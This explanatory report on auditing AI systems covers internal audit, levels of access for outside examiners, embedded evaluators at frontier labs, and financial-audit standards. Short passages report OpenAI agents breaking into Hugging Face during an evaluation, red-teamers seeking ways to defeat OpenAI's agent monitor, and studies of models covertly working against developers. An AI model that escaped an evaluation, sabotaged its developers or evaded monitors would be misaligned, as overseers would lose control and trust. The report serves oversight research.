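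A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) contains only the failures that someone thought of. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked the FMEAs of two teams in a British hospital that had each analysed the use of two antibiotics. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, they compared the teams' description of the process with what staff did on the wards, showed the findings to other health professionals, and compared the findings with the hospital's incident reports. A software company could similarly compare its FMEA with customer complaints after launch.

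### Reflection

Finally, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and write a repair plan with the engineers. For the photo booth, they might recommend retraining the detector on more varied faces, leaving the smile trigger off unless the customer chooses it, and telling customers how the booth stores their images. The consultancy could then go ahead with the booth. It might delay or cancel the child abuse tool, because the stakes are much higher and the team may not be able to make the necessary repairs.

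The auditors file the documents in a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, and summarise them in a report. But SMACTR doesn't specify how large a difference in error rates between groups is acceptable. Raji and colleagues suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Until a company sets a threshold, its auditors can report the difference but can't say whether the system passes.

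### What insiders can do

A company's own team can look at the training data and at intermediate versions of the model, while outside examiners often see only the model's outputs. The team can trace a bad result back to a dataset and to the person who chose it. It can also recommend changes to how the company develops all its products, such as requiring a datasheet for every new dataset.

Like the people who write an impact assessment, internal auditors can act before launch, while the company can still drop the product, as Amazon did with its hiring algorithm. Under SMACTR, the auditors inform the launch decision, but the company's leaders make it.

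Raji and colleagues call the process "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they regard the slowness as necessary in a fast-moving industry. They don't cover how a company should choose which systems to audit, so a company could follow the method faithfully on low-risk products such as photo booths and never apply it to its dangerous systems.

### Why insiders may go easy on a system

Internal auditors work for the company whose product they examine. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes objectivity difficult and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. The pressure is greater at frontier companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) points out that the people who test a model during development are often the people who built it. They want to release it, so they may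 unintentionally play down a worrying result. Several companies have promised to pause development if their safeguards prove inadequate, but a pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate.

Formal authority may not be enough to resist this pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. OpenAI's policy had a Safety Advisory Group review risks and advise the company's leaders, but the leaders could decide without it. Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) urges investors to test whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target.

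Secrecy is another weakness. Internal auditors report mainly to colleagues, and the company decides what anyone else learns. The public can't tell a strict audit from a lenient one, or find out whether managers acted on the findings. Raji and colleagues hope outside auditors can use internal audit documents, but they can do so only if the company hands them over.

Auditors may also end up reviewing their own work. The employees who know enough to audit a frontier model are likely to come from the teams that built its safeguards. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before such people audit controls they recently helped design. Under SMACTR, auditors may write missing documents and help draft the repair plan, so if the same people return a year later, they will be partly judging their own work.

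### An audit team that reports to the board

The usual remedy in other industries is to change whom the auditors report to. In corporate governance, "internal audit" has a narrower meaning than in SMACTR. Schuett describes it as a permanent unit, independent of senior management, that examines how well the company manages its risks and reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee.

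This unit is the third line in the Three Lines Model, a scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors that many people still call the "three lines of defence":

1. The first line builds and sells the product and is responsible for managing its risks. At an AI company, this would include the researchers who train a model.
2. The second line advises the first, monitors it and challenges its decisions. Risk and compliance teams usually belong here.
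3. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and tells the board what it finds.

External auditors and regulators are outside all three lines of defense. A SMACTR team's place depends on whom it reports to. If it reports to the head of risk, it is part of the second line, but Schuett's earlier paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), suggests that the third line could use the same method.

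Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so they may hear only what the executives want them to. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell it whether that estimate is credible. Schuett also thinks internal audit could receive complaints from whistleblowers, such as an engineer whose manager has threatened to fire them for objecting to a release. This would also help with interviews, since a frightened employee is unlikely to be frank with an auditor who reports to the same manager.

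Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Schuett also warns that senior managers can capture the internal audit unit, and that its usefulness depends on how well its staff can spot bad practice.

Gomez and colleagues describe what an internal audit team could do at a frontier AI company. The team could audit the model (whether the tests for dangerous capabilities work), the systems around it (whether anyone would notice an intruder stealing the model) or the company's governance (whether the right people approved the release). Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about its capabilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheaper and stay current longer, but a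 company with excellent committees may still have safeguards that don't work. Gomez and colleagues propose auditing governance about once a year, examining fast-changing risks more often, and keeping some capacity for urgent reviews lasting six to eight weeks.

The company also has to decide who does the work:

| | Who does the audits | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Employees under a chief audit executive | They know the company, and secrets stay inside it | Outsiders may see the company as marking its own homework, and few people know both AI and auditing |
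| Co-sourced | Employees plus outside specialists, with the chief audit executive in charge | Outsiders add expertise and credibility, and the company can limit what they see | The two groups may duplicate work or disagree about who must follow up a finding |
| Outsourced | An outside firm | The company can start quickly with experienced auditors | Sensitive data leaves the company, the firm knows less about daily practice, and it may also sell consulting to its client |

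A company can change who does its internal audits over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outsiders, and by 2024 did most of it in-house. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who can bring in specialists. This seems sensible for frontier developers, since a stolen model could do great damage and so as few outsiders as possible should handle it.

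Internal auditors normally have a right to all the information they need. Gomez and colleagues say that if security concerns prevent this, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they couldn't check.

### Do AI companies have this function?

Schuett's 2022 paper found that most big technology companies had internal audit teams, but that these teams often neglected AI's risks to society. Medium-sized research labs usually had no such team. The 2023 paper reported, based only on public information, that frontier developers did not seem to have set up internal audit teams.

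Later scores show little change. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), published in July, rated five developers on whether they had an internal audit function involved in AI governance. Anthropic scored 25%, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero. In December, Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft the highest score of their twelve companies:

| Company | Score for internal audit |
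|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% |
| Anthropic, G42 | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, xAI | 10% |
| Amazon, Cohere, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI | 0% |

Microsoft's policy subjects its AI safety framework to the company's ordinary "independent internal audit", but it is unclear whether the auditors examine AI risks or only check whether staff followed procedure. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promises internal audits of compliance with its policy. Anthropic promises internal compliance reviews but doesn't name an internal audit function. The two sets of scores use almost the same criteria, so their agreement means less than it seems to.

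A zero in the December study means that a company's published safety policy doesn't commit it to internal audit of AI risks, though the company may still have internal auditors. Listed companies, which include Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA, normally have such teams. They may examine only the accounts, or they may do AI work that the company hasn't disclosed. Anthropic, which plans to list, registered its shares for sale in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, and investors will probably expect it to have an internal audit team. The board would decide whether that team also checks the tests for dangerous capabilities.

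## How does an outside examiner gather evidence, and what access does it need?

An internal audit team can read the code, inspect the training data and find out whom to interview. An outside examiner starts without any of this, but can test a product already on the market, as any customer could, or ask the company to share more.

### Testing without the company's permission

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, each sold software that predicted a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru tested all three for *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and labelled each by gender and by skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology. They sent the photographs to each service and compared the results with the labels.

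Microsoft's software got 6.3% of the photographs wrong overall, but it misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publication, and all three companies released new versions within months. In a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions and through software from two more companies, Amazon and Kairos.

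| Service | Error rate for lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first study all improved, while the two newly tested companies, Amazon and Kairos, did about as badly as the others had in 2017. Public criticism probably prompted the improvements, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Amazon disputed the findings, correctly pointing out that guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are. The researchers had tested only how well the systems guessed gender.

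The tests showed that the services made more mistakes on darker-skinned women, but not why. The training photographs may have included too few such women, and only the companies could check this. The tests also did not show how customers used the software.

Another weakness of the retest was that the companies already knew about the photographs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers who know what a test contains can correct the outputs on it without fixing the underlying fault. There is no evidence that any of the three companies did this, but a test from outside could not rule it out.

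### What each kind of access allows

Buolamwini and Gebru had "black-box" access, meaning they could choose the inputs and see the outputs but nothing in between. Casper and colleagues compare this with "grey-box" access to some of a model's internals and "white-box" access to all of them. They add "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built the system and how people use it.

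The table applies these categories to the program that scores job applications:

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Does the score change if only the applicant's name changes? | Did the model reject an answer, or did a separate filter remove it? |
| Partial internals, such as probabilities (grey-box) | How close was the program to the opposite decision? | Could brief retraining bring back a bias that the developer had suppressed? |
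| Full weights (white-box) | Does the suppressed bias return after retraining? | Did the developer know about the bias before launch? |
| Documents, data and staff interviews (outside-the-box) | Whose past hiring decisions did the program learn from? | How would the program score an application that nobody has tried? |

An auditor querying a program that screens job applications can try only a tiny fraction of the possible applications, so the result depends on how well the auditor guesses which ones will expose problems. This makes queries unreliable for finding rare failures, such as a hidden phrase that makes the program approve anyone who uses it. A program can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning.

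*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries. It points out that they give concrete evidence about the actual system, work regardless of how the developer built it, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, which is consistent with Casper and colleagues' argument that such access often isn't enough. How much more an auditor needs depends on the criterion. An auditor can compare the selection rates of men and women using only the program's outputs, but a developer's claim that its model *cannot* help someone build a weapon is much harder to test that way.

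An auditor with partial access to a text model's internals can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. The auditor can then change a request a little at a time and check whether a forbidden answer is becoming more likely. With queries alone, the auditor would see the same refusal every time until a request succeeded.

**Full weights.** The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour. An auditor who has them can calculate how a small change to any part of the input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures automatically. They can also study which internal processes lead to a bad answer, and briefly retrain the model to test whether it still has a dangerous ability that its safeguards suppress. Failing to break a model with these tools is better evidence of safety than failing to break it with queries.

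A company can allow nearly all of this without handing over the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the company's computers but can't copy the model.

**Documents, data and interviews.** An auditor can learn things from documents and staff interviews that even full access to a model's weights wouldn't reveal, such as where the training data came from and who approved it. The company's own test results also help an outsider decide where to look. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, used this kind of evidence to review Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

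An examiner can find some faults only by reading a company's documents, because testing a model doesn't reveal flaws in the company's argument about it. METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered AI that automates AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions.

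Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Otherwise, a reader who learns that an auditor "found no problems" can't tell whether the auditor had months of access to the model's weights and the company's staff or spent an afternoon typing questions into the model.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

An auditor may have deep access and still depend on the company's honesty. If the company supplies a set of weights, for example, the auditor may have only its word that these are the weights its customers use. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

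1. **AAL-1** is the best of existing practice. The auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company.
2. **AAL-2** requires more confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at how the company as a whole manages risk.
3. **AAL-3** has the auditor take still less for granted and check a wider range of systems and processes.
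4. **AAL-4** would involve continuous checking, and the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They don't consider the top two levels feasible yet. The access they propose includes model internals, training processes, governance records, staff interviews and records of how the company allocates its computing power. The computing records could help an auditor notice a large training run that nobody had mentioned.

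How long an audit takes depends partly on how fast its subject changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They suggest periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it holds, and would expire when they no longer apply.

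### Examining more than the model

A hiring program may combine a language model, a filter, a cut-off score and a screen that shows recruiters only the best applicants. Even if each part works as intended, the combination can treat people unfairly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* cites a finding that more than 57% of responsible AI measures target the model and only 3% target the full system.

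Kim and colleagues have built a prototype method for outsiders to examine a whole system. The examiner first fills in a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding that the system is worth building to monitoring it in use. They then interview the people on the chart, using a set of questions for each role, and also speak to users and the communities the system affects. Next, they compare the interviews, data, models and test results with a table of good practice. Finally, they write a report recommending improvements.

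Like SMACTR, the method for internal teams, this one combines interviews with documents and tests. Raji, Smart and colleagues illustrated SMACTR with imaginary products, but Kim and colleagues tried their method on two real ones, a tool that a large private company uses to tag business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that examiners can use the method in different organisations to find problems specific to each system, though they need to adapt it and choose the right time to use it.

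There is little evidence so far. The researchers applied their own method, and they accept that a less formal audit might have found similar problems. They expect a standard method to help mainly by letting readers compare systems, but two systems are too few to test that.

The literature on auditing whole systems is no more mature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon) screened 4,259 documents and found only 58 that dealt with how AI components work together. Almost two-thirds of the 58 propose a method instead of applying an existing one, so the review's finding that most of the audits lacked an independent external auditor reflects how researchers design audits as much as what auditors do. The review also found that access to information strongly influenced the design of the audits, so some researchers may have left out an outside auditor because they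 didn't expect a company to let one in. Its searches were run in November 2024, two years before the leading AI companies began to give outsiders desks in their offices.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Outside evaluators had usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this testing could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss weaknesses in the company's monitoring and procedures.

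In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes.

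OpenAI chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators and named them on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the fullest accounts of the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
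| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Scope | The risks of Anthropic's models | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
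| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Two reports | One report, with no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

OpenAI's other two evaluators are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed during its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

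Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

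The terms are still better than those of a year earlier. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything and to keep the terms of the agreement confidential. Transluce has published its terms and will report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes with OpenAI over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report.

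Two of the remaining limits can keep important evidence from being published. Transluce can't publish results about internal models, although Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or there is independent evidence for it, though it can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Interviews are often the only way to learn why people made a decision, but this rule makes them the hardest evidence to publish.

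Insider access lets examiners test internal systems that they could not examine through a company's released models. An employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to METR, they found several new vulnerabilities. METR had carried out a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

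### Secrecy and security

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything an evaluator sees. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Companies also worry about theft, because each person who can copy a model's weights is another person a thief could steal them from.

The worry about theft has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

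Evaluators can reduce this risk. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by code name. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work through a restricted connection or in a secure room, under contracts like those auditors sign in other industries. Transluce's staff will work in OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

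Companies have sometimes argued that auditors don't need deep access. While lobbying the EU over the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is also hard to reconcile with the faults METR has since found in Anthropic's risk report and OpenAI's monitoring.

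Secure rooms keep evidence from leaking, but a company may also fear what competitors will learn from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

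Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and sometimes to a regulator, and a shorter version to everyone else. This seems better than publishing trade secrets or keeping the whole report private, but the public would still have to trust the auditor's judgement. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Heavily redacting a report makes its tests harder for others to repeat.

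Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that readers should rely on METR in this way, arguing that it has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its willingness to publish criticism of Anthropic counts in its favour, but a company can still end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced work with another evaluator, concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Illinois is the first case in which auditors of frontier developers get a legal right of access instead of relying on permission.

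## How is responsibility divided when one party assesses and another verifies?

Many AI audit laws borrow their division of labour from financial auditing. A company's management makes a statement and is responsible for its accuracy. An outside auditor tests the statement against criteria and is responsible only for the resulting opinion. A regulator oversees both the company and the auditor.

### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

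The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 deals with internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. For example, a company might require a second employee to approve any payment above $10,000.

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*15 USC 7262*) requires a company's annual report to state that management is responsible for maintaining adequate controls. The report must also contain management's own assessment of how effective those controls were at the end of the financial year. Section 404(b), as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2012), requires the accounting firm that audits the company to "attest to, and report on" management's assessment as part of its ordinary audit.

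In the example, management would state that the approval rule was working, and the auditor would check some large payments for the second approval. If many payments lacked it and the auditor carelessly missed this, management would be responsible for the failed control and the false statement, and the auditor would be responsible for the unsound opinion.

| | Section 404 | The hiring program, on the same model |
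|---|---|---|
| Management | Maintains the controls and states whether they work | The employer states that a recruiter reviews every rejection |
| Auditor | Gives an opinion on the controls | An outside auditor gives an opinion on whether this is true |
| Regulator | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes rules for companies, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for their auditors and inspects them | One public authority does both jobs, or two share them |

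The auditing standard now in force, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, requires more than the wording of the act suggests, because the auditor must give an opinion on the controls themselves, using the same criteria as management. A single "material weakness", meaning a flaw that could plausibly let a serious error into the accounts, makes the controls ineffective even if the accounts turn out to be correct. Even if management honestly reports such a weakness, the auditor can't call the controls effective. Lawmakers who require AI audits have the same choice between asking the auditor whether the company's report is accurate and asking whether the system is good enough.

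Critics have long complained that section 404 costs smaller companies too much. Part (b) already exempts many small and newly listed companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7262*, and in May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, told the SEC that about 81% of the domestic companies in its analysis could skip the auditor's attestation. Their managers would still have to assess the controls under part (a), but no auditor would have to check the assessment.

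### How much assurance, and which errors matter

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that auditors use in many countries. One of them, the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), covers assurance about almost anything other than past financial results, so an auditor could apply it to a claim about AI. It distinguishes two levels of assurance:

- **Reasonable assurance.** The auditor collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, such as "the statement is accurate in all material respects".
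- **Limited assurance.** The auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. The conclusion is only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

Suppose the employer claims that a recruiter reviewed every rejection in 2026. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the head of recruitment, read the procedure and compare the monthly totals of rejections and reviews. If the totals differed, the auditor would have to investigate until it was clear whether the claim was materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might also trace a random sample of rejections to the review records and check whether the software can send an unreviewed rejection.

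An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people who will use the report. Besides size, ISAE 3000 lists considerations such as how many people the matter affects, whether the error was deliberate, and whether a result misses a threshold.

An error can be material because it moves a result across a threshold. Suppose the hiring program passes 200 of 500 men, and the developer reports that it passes 162 of 500 women. The impact ratio is 0.81, just above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The auditor finds that the developer counted four women twice among those who passed, so the true number is 158 and the ratio is 0.79. This error is material because the program now falls below the threshold. The same mistake probably wouldn't be material if it lowered the ratio from 0.95 to 0.93.

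Materiality also affects how much testing the auditor has to do. If recruiters skipped 5% of the reviews, a random sample of 60 rejections would miss the problem about 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). If they skipped 1%, the same sample would miss it 55% of the time, and the auditor would need about 300 rejections to be equally sure of finding a case. Someone therefore has to decide whether 1% matters before the auditor can plan the test. Under ISAE 3000, the threshold for what matters is the same for both levels of assurance, because it depends on what readers need to know.

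### When an auditor can use the company's own work

An internal audit team may already have done some of these checks. The IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) tells external auditors of financial statements when they can use such work. The team must pass three tests:

1. Its position in the company must support its objectivity, for example because it reports to the board.
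2. Its members must be competent.
3. It must work systematically, with documented procedures and quality control.

If the team fails any of these, the external auditor can't use its work at all, and skill doesn't make up for a lack of objectivity. If it passes, the external auditor reads its reports, examines its working papers and must repeat some of the work. For example, if the employer's internal auditors traced 300 rejections to the review records, the external auditor could recheck 40 of them or trace 40 others.

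The external auditor makes all the significant judgements, including where the main risks lie and whether the tests were sufficient. In ISA 610's accounting example, internal auditors working under the external auditor's direction check how long customers' bills have been overdue, but they are not allowed to decide whether the company has set aside enough money for bills that customers will never pay. In the hiring audit, internal auditors could count the reviews, but the external auditor would decide whether a four-second glance at an application qualifies as one. The riskier the matter and the more judgement it takes, the more the external auditor has to do directly.

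Using the internal team's work doesn't reduce the external auditor's responsibility for the audit opinion. Internal auditors aren't independent of the company, however good they are. If the external auditor could blame them for a mistake, readers would be relying partly on the company's word about itself, which the audit is meant to avoid.

These rules would limit how much of a frontier AI company's own work an auditor could rely on. If the researchers who build a model also test it, then under ISA 610 their tests would count as part of the company's own controls, which the auditor has to examine. The PCAOB is somewhat more flexible and lets auditors use other employees' work, unless those employees have little objectivity or competence. An outside auditor might also find little internal audit work to use, since few frontier developers publicly commit to internal audits of AI risks.

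### The criterion audit

The fullest attempt to adapt this model to AI is the "criterion audit", which Lam and colleagues propose in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). An independent auditor decides whether an AI system meets published criteria derived from a law or standard. Each criterion must be specific enough for the auditor to say clearly whether the evidence satisfies it.

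The auditor can test the system directly or verify tests that the company has done. Lam and colleagues consider direct testing a better protection against rubber-stamping, while verification is more efficient for a company that has many algorithms and its own audit team. They use verification in their worked example, an audit of hiring software. It has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and what testing it has had, using a questionnaire or interviews.
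2. The company submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor reviews it, asks for more documents or interviews where necessary, and forms an initial opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading communication logs or watching the company rerun a calculation, and reaches a final opinion.
4. The auditor publishes a report that gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may see a draft first, but only to point out factual errors and important omissions.
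5. The system receives a certificate stating whether it passed or failed.

The criteria cover the bias test itself, the people responsible for bias risks and the company's risk assessment. The table applies some of them to the program that scores job applications:

| The developer's claim | Evidence | What the auditor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The test data suit the purpose | Where the data came from, their dates and the reasons for choosing them | Are the data recent, and do they resemble real applications? |
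| An applicant "passes" by getting an interview | Reasons for this definition, the cut-off score and the default settings | Would the share of applicants hired be a better measure? |
| The impact ratio for women is 0.70 | The calculation, its margin of error and an explanation of why women do worse | Is the calculation right, and is the explanation convincing? |
| A committee manages bias risks | Its written duties, records of its work and interviews | Can it change the product, and had it done its job before the audit began? |
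| The developer has assessed the risks | The assessment and interviews with its authors | Did they consider the people affected, and how likely and severe the harm is? |

The auditor also has to compare the answers with each other. Lam and colleagues give the example of a risk assessment which notes that candidates on the first page of results are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. The auditor should then check whether the bias test accounts for page position. A test that counted everyone on the list as "selected" could miss most of the effect.

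Everyone on Lam's team worked for BABL AI, which had sold audits of this kind since 2022. They disclose this, and their experience makes the method unusually concrete. But the auditors also wrote the criteria, including governance and risk assessment requirements that aren't in the law they use as an example. Another firm could write easier criteria for the same law, and a company could choose the auditor most likely to pass it.

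### What financial auditors have that AI auditors lack

Financial auditors have one set of standards for what companies report and another for how to check it. AI auditors can borrow much of the second set from ISAE 3000. Reporting standards for AI are harder to find, because ISAE 3000 requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor who can't find suitable criteria must turn the work down unless the law requires them to do it. A company principle such as "our AI is fair" would probably not qualify. Lam and colleagues found that several independent bodies had written criteria for AI, but that industry had not widely adopted any of them.

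Financial auditors must qualify for a licence, and they can lose the right to practise. Training courses for AI auditors exist, but Lam and colleagues report that auditors learn mostly on the job, including how to decide borderline cases. They also warn of what the accounting scholar Michael Power calls a "regress of mistrust", in which the public relies on the auditor instead of the company, and somebody must then check the auditor. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and a similar "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

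A financial auditor can be sued over a careless opinion by the client and, in some circumstances, by investors who relied on it. Courts judge the auditor's care largely by the profession's standards. Without such standards for AI audits, it would be hard for an applicant rejected by an audited AI system to prove that the auditor was negligent, or for a careful auditor to prove that it was not. The applicant's claim would be harder still because they have no contract with the auditor. Lam and colleagues worry about auditors' liability for false assurance. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, designed so that injured people still have someone to sue.

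AI auditors also lack an agreed set of verdicts. A financial auditor can conclude that the accounts are fair, fair with exceptions, or not fair, or can decline to give an opinion and explain why. Lam and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, although the EU's rules for platform audits define three outcomes. Without the option to decline, an auditor who couldn't get enough evidence might feel obliged to choose between a pass and a fail.

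### What an opinion covers

Readers often think an audit opinion covers more than it does, a problem that accountants call the expectation gap. A clean opinion means only that a company's accounts present its finances fairly, but an investor may take it to mean that the company is healthy. A company close to bankruptcy can still receive a clean opinion if its accounts report its condition accurately.

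The gap could be wider for AI. If the developer states that its program's impact ratio is 0.70 and the auditor confirms the figure, the auditor gives a clean opinion even though the program fails the four-fifths rule. A job applicant who heard only that the program had "passed an audit" would probably assume it met the rule. A program with a ratio below 0.80 can also pass the criterion audit if the developer justifies the result.

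The same problem arises when a frontier developer claims to have run every test in its safety policy before releasing a model. An auditor can confirm that the tests were run without saying whether they were any good.

When a law dictates the wording of an auditor's report, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to consider whether readers might misunderstand the conclusion and whether an explanation would help. If an explanation wouldn't help, the auditor must decline the work unless the law requires it. An auditor who is legally required to do the work anyway can't claim to have followed the standard. For the hiring program, one added sentence could prevent most of the confusion: "This opinion confirms the figure and does not mean that the program is fair."

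### Can the standards come later?

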